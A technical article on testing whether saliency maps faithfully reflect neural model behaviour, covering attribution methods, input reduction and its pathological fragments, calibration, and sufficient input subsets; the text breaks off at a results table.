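# Testing whether saliency maps reflect what a neural model does: input reduction, model pathologies and perturbation tests

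## Saliency maps and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map, or attribution, is a set of scores meant to measure how much each feature of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, mattered to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap laid over the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed early maps of this kind for a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, and many competing methods have followed.

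Developers use saliency maps to find faults in a model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that a doctor could also use one to see which part of a scan led to a network's recommendation. Both uses require the map to be right about the model, but a map can look sensible and still be wrong. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the word that a standard method ranked least important. They found that models still made the same prediction when the only words left were one or two that meant nothing to people. Researchers have devised a range of tests that check maps against the model's behaviour instead of a reader's expectations.

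### Four ways to score a sentence

A sentiment classifier reads a film review and outputs a probability that the review is positive. For example, it might predict "positive" for the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" with a probability of 0.90, which is the model's confidence (all numbers here are invented). Its confidence might fall to 0.35 without "wonderful", rise to 0.96 without "thin" and stay at 0.90 without the first "the". A word's saliency score here is the drop in confidence when that word is deleted, so the scores are 0.55 for "wonderful", −0.06 for "thin" and 0 for the first "the". A full map has nine scores, one per word.

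This method is leave-one-out importance. Feng and colleagues write it as

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ),

where x is the input, xᵢ is its i-th word, y is the label the model predicts for the whole input, and f is the model's confidence in that label. A positive score marks evidence for the prediction and a negative score marks evidence against it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, ran a close variant on real film reviews, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. One negative review read "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". There "revelatory" scored −0.90, which means that the model did better once the word was gone.

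Leave-one-out is easy to understand but slow, because it needs a fresh run of the model for every feature. The gradient is much faster to compute, because a single backward pass yields it for all features at once. It is the rate at which the model's output changes as a feature changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the size of each weight measures the importance of its input. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given input (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the gradient gives the weights of that function. They took the absolute value of the gradient, so their maps do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

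A third method multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. If the slope stayed constant down to zero, the output would fall by exactly this product, which is the leave-one-out score with zero in place of the feature. In text models, each word is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient. Feng and colleagues used this shortcut throughout and report that it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. This agreement isn't guaranteed elsewhere, because the slope at one point may be a poor guide to the slope further away, and setting an embedding to zero is not quite the same as deleting a word and closing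 the gap.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the changing slope by averaging it. The user first picks an input x′ made up of replacement values, which are whatever goes where a feature was removed: black pixels for an image, say, or zero embeddings for text. The method then moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

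IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

Here α runs from 0, where every feature has its replacement value, to 1, where the input is intact. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Computing the scores takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations instead of one.

### Two models small enough to check by hand

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two methods, the gradient and gradient times input, rank the same features in opposite orders. A linear model, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, regardless of the amounts invested. If the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second,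 gradient times input attributes $105,000 to the first and $10,000 to the second, so it ranks the first investment higher.

Both maps are correct. The gradient shows where an extra dollar would earn most, while gradient times input shows where the $115,000 came from. Readers go wrong when they use one map to answer the question that the other answers. Because this model is linear, leave-one-out and integrated gradients (both with zero as the replacement value) agree exactly with gradient times input.

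That agreement disappears when features can substitute for each other. Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "good" and 0 if it does not, let x₂ do the same for "great", and let the model's score for "positive" be min(1, x₁ + x₂), so that either word is enough for a score of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small network that behaves this way. When both words are present, deleting either one leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of zero, although deleting both lowers the output to 0. The gradient is also zero for both words, because the function is flat wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from both words absent to both present. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each word is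 credited with one half.

| Method | First investment | Second investment | "good" | "great" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 105,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 105,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither integrated gradients nor a cleverer formula can fully solve the problem, because one number per feature cannot record how features interact. Suppose the scores had to match the effect of every possible deletion. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so each word must score 0. Deleting both lowers the model's score from 1 to 0, so the two word scores must sum to 1, which is impossible if each is 0. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none of the methods they compare, including leave-one-out and integrated gradients, can match the effects of deleting sets of features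 of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

Methods also differ in how they assign importance when two features are redundant. An experiment in *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) used an image containing two patches, either of which was enough to produce the same output. Extremal Perturbation, a method that looks for a small region sufficient to preserve the prediction, tended to highlight one patch and ignore the other. Most other methods highlighted both, but at least one of them, Guided Backpropagation, also highlighted a patch that had no influence on the output, so highlighting both is weaker evidence in a method's favour than it seems.

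### Faithfulness and plausibility

The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it reflects what the model does on a given input. Its plausibility is how reasonable it looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that many papers confuse the two, which they consider dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation. An unfaithful explanation is worse in this case if it is convincing.

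They also imagine a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task because they would learn to trust the model when the heatmap looked sensible. Yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so users performing better is not evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

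Feng and colleagues give a real example of the opposite case, a faithful map that looks absurd. A reading-comprehension model was given a passage about where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without the word "Broncos", a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the model still gave the same correct answer with almost the same confidence. A leave-one-out map that leaves "Broncos" unmarked will look wrong to readers, but it accurately shows the effect of deleting that word.

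Ancona and colleagues point out that judging maps by eye therefore favours methods whose output people already expect. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and would exclude human judgement of explanations from faithfulness tests altogether, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They would also exclude human-provided correct labels, since an explanation should work for a model's errors too. This seems right for faithfulness, though it leaves open whether people find a faithful map useful.

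Making the definition precise has proved harder. For medical images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. The leave-one-out map of "good" and "great" fails this standard, even though each of its scores is a correct measurement. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that different formal criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

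### Why tests of faithfulness are indirect

The simplest test would be to compare a map with the correct one. Anybody can work out what the inputs do in the two toy models, but a trained network with millions of weights normally has no correct map to compare against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write that every feature needs a separate score but there is only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. Each method produces a single map by adding its own assumptions, such as the choice of replacement value, and the resulting maps differ a good deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

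Sometimes there may be no fact to settle the dispute. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and replacement values of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input at 1, which determines the output. A method from the theory of cost-sharing, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

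Researchers can test a saliency map by changing the input or the model and comparing the outcome with what the map implies. Some tests perturb the input. If a map ranks "wonderful" first, deleting "wonderful" should hurt the prediction more than deleting "plot". Measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency use this idea to score maps. Other tests perturb the model, for example by scrambling its weights, and check whether the map changes as well. Both kinds of test rely on an assumption about how the map relates to the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg find that deletion tests rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. They do not necessarily endorse this assumption, and the model of "good" and "great" violates it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation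 problem, partly because conclusions vary across tasks and models.

Deletion can also produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on, so that its output there was never fitted to data. A photograph with a hundred black pixels scattered over it, or a sentence missing its verb, may be such an input. If the model's confidence falls, the reason may be that the deleted pixels carried the evidence or only that the damaged picture is strange, and Wang and colleagues note how hard it is to separate the two. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that earlier evaluations typically removed words or replaced them with fixed values, and both practices risk this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses it in the definition of faithfulness. A map counts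 as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a set tolerance, and only if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Most existing models would fail the training condition for most deletions.

### The model, the map or the test

When a map looks wrong or scores badly, the fault may lie in the model, the map or the test. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to distinguish these, so they judged methods by axioms such as completeness. Axioms are at best a partial remedy, since, as Wang and colleagues caution, a method can satisfy them and still produce nothing meaningful.

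In the Broncos question, the fault lies with the model. It should need the team's name but does not, and Feng and colleagues say explicitly that the interpretation method has not failed there. A map is at fault when it misses something the model does respond to. One example is the one-input function min(1, x), which Sundararajan and colleagues use in an equivalent form. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1, so it is wrong to read the gradient as x's contribution.

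The test can be at fault even when no input is out of distribution. Suppose an integrated-gradients map splits the credit equally between "good" and "great", and a tester deletes one of them and sees the output stay at 1. By the standard of a one-word deletion test, the map has failed, because it gave half the credit to a word whose removal changed nothing. Deleting both words would have dropped the output to 0, a change equal to the sum of the two scores.

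## How input reduction works and what it found

Deleting a single word may not reveal what a model depends on, because another word can take its place, as "great" can for "good". Input reduction, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore deletes words one after another. It removes the word that a saliency map ranks lowest, rescores the remaining words, and repeats for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. People who use saliency maps mostly look at the highest-ranked words, but input reduction starts with the lowest. If the low-ranked words are unimportant, the important ones should remain at the end.

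### The deletion loop

For a classifier, the basic procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the full input and record the label it predicts.
2. Score each word by gradient times input, taking the model's confidence in that label as the output.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the model on what remains. If the label is the same, go back to step 2. If the label has changed, put the last word back and stop.

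Input reduction uses gradient times input to approximate leave-one-out scores, because computing them exactly after every deletion would be slow. It doesn't use the correct answer, so it also works on examples the model gets wrong.

"Lowest" means most negative, not closest to zero. In the invented film review from the previous section, "thin" scored −0.06 and the first "the" scored 0, so the loop would delete "thin" first and the model's confidence would rise. This order of deletion favours inputs on which the model is confident, even though step 4 checks only the label and would let confidence fall a long way. A model may therefore be more confident on the reduced input than on the original partly because the search removed evidence against the prediction.

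### Why a beam search finds shorter inputs

The basic loop deletes one word at a time and never goes back, so an early deletion can prevent it from finding the shortest input that keeps the prediction. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" for any review that contains "great", and also for any review that contains both "well" and "acted". Given the review "a great film, well acted throughout", the loop can delete any one of these three words without changing the prediction. If it deletes "great" first, it must keep both "well" and "acted" and ends with two words. If it deletes "well" first, "acted" is no longer needed, and it ends with "great" alone.

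Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest inputs they could find, since these would probably mean the least to a reader, so they added a beam search. A beam search follows several alternatives in parallel and so avoids some of these traps. At each step it may delete any of the few lowest-ranked words, and the number of candidates is

max(1, min(k, L − 3)),

where k is the maximum beam size, which they set to five, and L is the number of words left. With eight or more words left the search considers five candidates. It considers four when seven words are left, three when six are left and two when five are left. From four words down it is back to deleting the lowest-ranked word only.

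Larger beams gave comparable results. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, used a beam of three and found that a larger one rarely changed the outcome. However, a beam makes input reduction less useful for testing a saliency map. Some of the deleted words are only among the lowest-ranked few, so a very short result is weaker evidence about the map's bottom-ranked word than it would be with the basic loop.

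### Three tasks and three models of the time

Feng and colleagues ran the search on the validation sets of three datasets, each of which pairs two inputs. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model receives a paragraph and a question and must answer with a span, a run of words copied from the paragraph. In SNLI, it receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). In VQA, it receives a picture and a question about it.

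The input reduction experiments shortened the question in SQuAD and VQA and the hypothesis in SNLI. They left the paragraph, picture or premise whole, so even the shortest SQuAD question was given to the model with a full paragraph. Longpre and colleagues explain that the SQuAD paragraph shouldn't be shortened because the answer has to come from it, so deleting words there changes which answers are possible. A search could delete everything except the answer, leaving the model nothing else to choose.

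The models were DrQA for SQuAD, BiMPM for SNLI and a network called Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer for VQA. All three date from 2017 and process text with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words one at a time. They were ordinary research models in 2018 but are tiny by today's standards. The copy of DrQA that Longpre and colleagues later trained had 31.5 million parameters.

The search cut the average SQuAD question from 11.5 words to 2.27, the average SNLI hypothesis from 7.5 to 1.50 and the average VQA question from 6.2 to 2.30. Feng and colleagues required the model to predict the same label throughout and, for SQuAD, exactly the same span. They did not require it to stay as confident, but its confidence fell only slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. They briefly report similar results on two tasks with a single input, the sentiment of film reviews and the trivia game Quizbowl.

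### From a question to a fragment

In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", DrQA correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did", DrQA gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

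The Broncos question from the previous section shows what happens as words are removed. DrQA predicts the first and last words of an answer separately, so each step has two confidences. The model gave the correct answer, "Stanford University", at every step.

| Word just deleted | Question as the model received it | Confidence in first word | Confidence in last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
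| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable because it could then refer to either of the two teams. Yet the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question, and removing it barely changed the model's confidence. The next four deletions changed the confidence just as little.

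Unlike the earlier deletions, the last one, "Where", cut the model's confidence roughly in half, although Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as staying high throughout. The search accepted the deletion because the answer span did not change. Someone who recorded only the answer would have missed the one word in the question that this model clearly relied on.

Many of the other reduced inputs are just as odd. With the premise "trucks racing", BiMPM labelled "there are vehicles" as entailed, and it gave the same label when only "are" was left. But in some cases a person could guess the label from the premise and the remaining word. For a premise about a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, the search shortened "the man is wearing a blue shirt" to "blue". For another, about a man adjusting dials, it shortened "a man is sleeping" to "sleeping". The label stayed "contradiction" in both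 cases.

The confidence figures for single examples also warrant some caution. Feng and colleagues show one VQA question, "What color is the flower?", twice. Both times the reduced form is "flower?" and the answer is "yellow", but reduction lowers the confidence from 0.827 to 0.819 in one place and raises it from 0.847 to 0.918 in the other. The example supports the claim that confidence stays high, but it doesn't show whether confidence rises or falls.

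### Whether people could use the fragments

A short question may still be answerable, so Feng and colleagues tested whether people could answer the reduced ones. For each task, they sampled 200 examples that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another group did it with the reduced ones. In a separate comparison, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by removing words at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

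| Task | Accuracy on original (%) | Accuracy on reduced (%) | Chose reduced over random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD row gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Human scores fell by more than 48 points on SQuAD and on SNLI entailment, and by about 35 on VQA. The model was bound to get every one of these examples right, because it had answered them correctly to begin with and the search stops before the answer changes. The human scores are therefore evidence of how little information the fragments hold for people. They don't provide a fair comparison between people and the model, because nobody searched for fragments on which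 people would keep their answers.

The SNLI results are much more mixed than the SQuAD ones. Accuracy on neutral examples fell only from 55.40% to 52.66%, but workers had found these hard even with the full hypothesis. Workers puzzled by a word such as "dancing", which neither follows from a premise nor clearly contradicts it, may well have picked "neutral". This would raise accuracy on neutral examples and lower it on entailment, where workers did worse than the 33% expected from guessing evenly among three labels. Accuracy on contradictions was still 60.60%, perhaps because a single word such as "blue" or "sleeping" can be enough to contradict a premise.

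Feng and colleagues describe the preference test results as almost fifty-fifty and conclude that the reduced inputs look nearly random to people. This fits SQuAD and two of the three SNLI classes, but not VQA, where workers chose the reduced question 61.60% of the time. If each of the 200 examples gave one independent choice and workers had no preference, the result would fall outside 43% to 57% only about one time in twenty. The SNLI entailment figure of 42.31% leans towards the random version, but it comes from only some of the SNLI examples, so it is harder to distinguish from chance.

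Asking people to answer the questions is a better check than asking which fragment they prefer. Longpre and colleagues did this with 100 SQuAD examples for each kind of question, including randomly shortened ones. People's answers exactly matched the correct one 82.3% of the time on full questions and 17.0% on randomly shortened ones. On reduced questions, the rate was 32.0% when the search had used BERT and 26.0% when it had used XLNet (both are language models pretrained on large amounts of text). Reduced questions therefore probably retain a little more that people can use than random fragments do, although with 100 examples the gap for XLNet is small.

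### The same search on pretrained models

BERT and XLNet were much better at reading comprehension than DrQA, but they didn't need more of the question. Longpre and colleagues found that the average SQuAD question shrank from 11.54 tokens to 2.32 with BERT and to 2.65 with XLNet. On five other question-answering datasets, the average question had between 8 and 19 tokens before reduction and between 1.05 and 2.55 after. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of the SQuAD cases.

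They also state that the most common reduced question on SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%. If so, BERT often needed no question at all. But randomly shortening those questions to the same length would also produce empty strings, so the reduced and random versions should be identical at least 40% of the time, and the reported match rate is about 1%. Perhaps they left empty questions out of that comparison. The average lengths don't depend on this discrepancy, so they are safer to rely on.

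### What the reduced input shows about the model and the map

Given the paragraph about Tesla and only the word "did" as the question, DrQA returned "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.91, and anyone with the same model can repeat this. If a developer expected the model to be unsure without a real question, this behavior is a fault in the model, whichever saliency method guided the deletions and even if someone had found the reduced question by luck. Feng and colleagues attribute such behavior mainly to overconfidence in models.

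The reduced input doesn't by itself prove that the original heatmap was wrong. Input reduction checks the original scores only for the first word it deletes, and in the Broncos question that score was right. Each later deletion is based on new scores, computed for the shortened question. The original heatmap didn't measure what would happen to "Where" once five other words were gone. A word can rank near the top in the full question and near the bottom in a shorter one without an error in either score.

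What the result does undermine is a common way of reading heatmaps. Feng and colleagues point out that the surviving words are often not the ones that the heatmap highlighted at the start. Anyone who took the highlighted words for the ones the prediction needs would be mistaken, since the model can do without them. The scores may be accurate and this reading of them still false. (How much the scores themselves shift as words disappear calls for a test of its own.)

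The model can reach its answer from "did" alone, but it may also have used other words when it had the whole question. In the toy model of "good" and "great", reduction leaves one of the two words, and which one is left may depend on how the program breaks a tie. A reduced input is one set of words that is enough for the answer, and there may be many others.

Some researchers use input reduction itself to explain models' predictions. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) treats the surviving words as the most important ones and uses them to look for why BERT-based sentiment classifiers make errors. It notes that this works only if the model's confidence is meaningful on unfamiliar input, and finds that most of the reduced examples it discusses can be interpreted sensibly. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification* (2021), Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour apply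 the idea to models that analyse computer programs. Their tool shrinks a program while keeping the model's prediction the same, and they conclude that the models often rely on just a few syntactic features. This seems a reasonable way to form hypotheses about a model. Reduction doesn't always leave nonsense, so a tester should look at what remains before calling the result a pathology.

### Running the test today

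Feng and colleagues published their code, which uses the neural-network framework Chainer. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) included input reduction in a more general toolkit, *AllenNLP Interpret*. They class it as an adversarial attack because it usually ends in nonsense that the model labels with high confidence. They also extended it to models that tag names in a sentence, running a separate search for each tag. In their example, the words "in downtown" were enough for the model to tag a location. The default beam size is three, and users can choose which part of the input to shorten and which tokens to leave alone. The toolkit is built on AllenNLP, a library that is no longer actively developed and whose maintainers offered bug fixes only until December 2022.

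TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models, has a recipe named after the 2018 paper, but it runs a different test. It ranks the words once, by exact leave-one-out on the full text, and then tries deletions in that order without scoring the words again. It has no beam search. It also never deletes stopwords, which are common words such as "the", so it could not have followed the path in the table for the Broncos question, where "the" is deleted twice. It works from the correct label instead of the predicted one, so it skips every input that the model gets wrong. Its average lengths are not comparable with the 2018 figures, and running the original test requires changing these settings or writing your own short loop.

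The basic loop stops when deleting the lowest-ranked word changes the label, even if a different word could be deleted without changing it. Longpre and colleagues stop only when deleting any remaining word would change the prediction. Even this doesn't guarantee the shortest input. For example, a sentiment model might label "not bad" and an empty review positive, but label "not" and "bad" negative on their own. Deleting either word from "not bad" would then change the label, but deleting both would not. A tester should also decide in advance whether an empty input counts as a result.

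Text generators have no single label to hold fixed, so the tester must define what counts as the same output. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) required exactly the same continuation, up to 25 tokens long, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. At each step they tried deleting each token in turn and kept one deletion that preserved the continuation. With Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, they could remove about 24 of the 39 tokens in an average prompt, or 61%. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) required only that the content of the output stay the same. It removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples, and more for the largest models it tested. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they count different units under different rules.

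Tokenization can also change the result. Most current models split rarer words into pieces, and deleting a piece may leave a different word. For example, "unhappy" could become "happy" without its first piece. Deleting whole words avoids this, but then the score for a word has to combine the scores of its pieces. TextAttack averages the pieces' gradients when it ranks words by gradient. Special tokens marking the start or end of the input should stay in place. Punctuation matters when inputs are this short, because a question mark that counts as a token is half the length of "flower?".

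A test report should give the label and the confidence at every step, and explain how the tester computed the confidence. For the Broncos question, Feng and colleagues give one probability for the first word of the answer and another for the last. Longpre and colleagues compute a single probability for the whole answer by comparing it with all other spans up to a maximum length of 30. The two methods could give different numbers for the same model.

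Another useful check is to run the model on questions shortened at random to the same lengths. This takes one extra run per example and shows whether almost any fragment of that length would have preserved the answer. For BERT on SQuAD, the F1 score was 87.7 on both the full and the reduced questions but only 26.4 on the random ones. BERT's answers therefore did depend on the question, since most random fragments changed them, and the search had found the fragments that didn't.

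## Why a model keeps its prediction on a nonsensical input

Researchers disagree about why DrQA still answers "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question is reduced to "did". Feng and colleagues think the model is overconfident because nothing in its training taught it to be unsure when an input makes no sense. A group based mostly at MIT found similar behaviour in image classifiers and thinks the fragments contain patterns that really do predict the label, even though people can't see them. A developer should change the training method if the problem is overconfidence, but would need better data if the model is relying on such patterns.

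### Confidence on inputs outside the training data

Training by maximum likelihood raises the probability p that a classifier gives to the correct label of each training example. The loss on an example, −log p, keeps falling after the model classifies it correctly, from 0.105 at p = 0.9 to 0.010 at p = 0.99, so training keeps pushing the confidence up. Every training example has a correct label, so training never includes an input for which the model should spread its probability evenly, and it does not directly constrain the model's confidence on such an input.

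Feng and colleagues class their reduced inputs as rubbish examples, inputs that people would assign to no class but a model classifies with high confidence. The term comes from work on images, where pure noise sometimes produced confident predictions. Noise looks nothing like a photograph, but a reduced question, such as the Broncos question without "Broncos", may be only one deletion away from a sensible one.

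Overfitting is one known cause of overconfidence. Late in training, a network can lower its loss by making its probabilities more extreme without getting any more examples right. If this were the cause here, copies of the model saved earlier in training should behave better. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data, and the earlier copies gave similar results. They conclude that the training objective has to change. Their result is evidence against late overfitting, but it is compatible with the explanation that the words left after reduction are still informative, because a network could learn a simple cue in its first pass.

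They also took 150 reduced SNLI inputs, fifty for each label, that they had found with BiMPM and gave them to a model with a different architecture, the Decomposable Attention Model. It made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, while guessing among three labels would match about a third of the time. A quirk of one network would be unlikely to carry over so well. But both models were trained on SNLI, and the people who wrote its hypotheses left artifacts that let a model learn the task without the premises. If writers often used "sleeping" to contradict a premise, both models could learn to associate that word with contradiction. The agreement between the models therefore fits learned artifacts at least as well as it fits overconfidence.

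### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling is a common remedy for overconfidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before that step:

p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σₖ exp(z_k / T).

The user chooses the temperature T on held-out examples so that confidence matches accuracy, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If there are only two labels and their raw scores differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2.

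Feng and colleagues object that temperature scaling, which they call Platt scaling, adjusts the overall confidence distribution and not the values for specific inputs. Suppose the gap in raw scores is 4 for both a full question and its fragment. At T = 2 the confidence falls to 0.88 for both, so the model is still as sure of the fragment as of the question. Dividing the scores by T also never changes which label has the highest score, so every fragment found by input reduction still gets the same label as the full input.

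Experiments on scrambled sentences support this. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, on MNLI, a dataset that poses the same task as SNLI. Temperature scaling and two other calibration methods all reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they only slightly lowered the average agreement score for reordered text, which is roughly the share of predicted labels that stay the same after reordering. The score was 82.4% without calibration and between 80.4% and 81.9% with it.

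### Sufficient input subsets

The rival explanation builds on a different deletion method. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold when all others are masked. In symbols, a subset S of the input x must satisfy f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S keeps the features in S and puts the dataset's average value in place of the rest. They find such subsets by backward selection:

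1. Mask each remaining feature in turn and measure the model's confidence without it.
2. Permanently mask the feature whose loss hurts the confidence least, and return to step 1 until no features are left.
3. Restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ.

Input reduction stops when the label changes, but this search continues until the input is empty, because confidence can fall below the threshold τ and then recover. The resulting subset is minimal only in the sense that masking any one of its features would take the confidence below τ. There may be a smaller subset that the search didn't test.

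A forward search, which starts from an empty input and adds the most helpful feature at each step, handles features that work together less well than a backward search does. Take a classifier that predicts "positive" for any review containing both "well" and "acted". Neither word raises the score alone, so a forward search has no basis for adding either one. A backward search starts with both words present, and removing either one changes the prediction.

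After finding one subset, the procedure masks it and looks for another among the remaining features. In the toy model where either "good" or "great" is enough, it returns two one-word subsets. This describes the model better than the leave-one-out map, which misses both words, or input reduction, which misses one. The subsets can also make sense to a reader. Carter and colleagues found subsets such as "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "creme brulee decadent" in beer reviews that a neural network rated positive for aroma.

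Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the method to CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships and birds. The subsets looked like nonsense. ResNet18, a standard image network, needed an average of only 2.53% of each photograph's 1,024 pixels, or about 26 pixels, to stay at least 99% confident. Temperature scaling raised the average to 3.54%.

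Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, where a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. It differs from overfitting because the patterns also hold in the test data, so test accuracy does not reveal it. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Rulers appeared when dermatologists already suspected cancer, so they predicted cancer within the dataset but would not help diagnose a new patient.

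The exhaustive search would need about four billion runs of the model per image on ImageNet, a benchmark of much larger photographs, so Carter and colleagues ranked pixels by gradient and masked 100 at a time. Inception v3, an older image network, needed an average of 9.14% of an image to stay 90% confident. In a photograph of a pizza, the remaining pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table.

Many ImageNet pixel subsets also clustered along the borders of the image, and Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Their checks on CIFAR-10 give some reason for caution, because although the subsets are all sufficient for the prediction, their position depends partly on the search. The gradient search favoured the edges there too, but the exhaustive search did not. For a smaller network called ResNet20, one cluster along the bottom border came from how the program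 broke ties, and the pixels moved towards the centre when it broke them at random.

### Training a new network on the fragments

Training a new network only on fragments can help distinguish between the two explanations. The new network should do well on fragments it hasn't seen if they contain a real signal about the class, and no better than guessing if they contain none.

For every training and test image in CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in backward selection, about 51 per image, and masked the rest. They then trained new networks on the masked training images and tested them on the masked test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with 5% of pixels chosen at random. The results for ResNet18 were as follows.

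| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.17 |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 94.76 |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.08 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 94.96 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.27 |
| Selected 5% | Full images | 20.86 |

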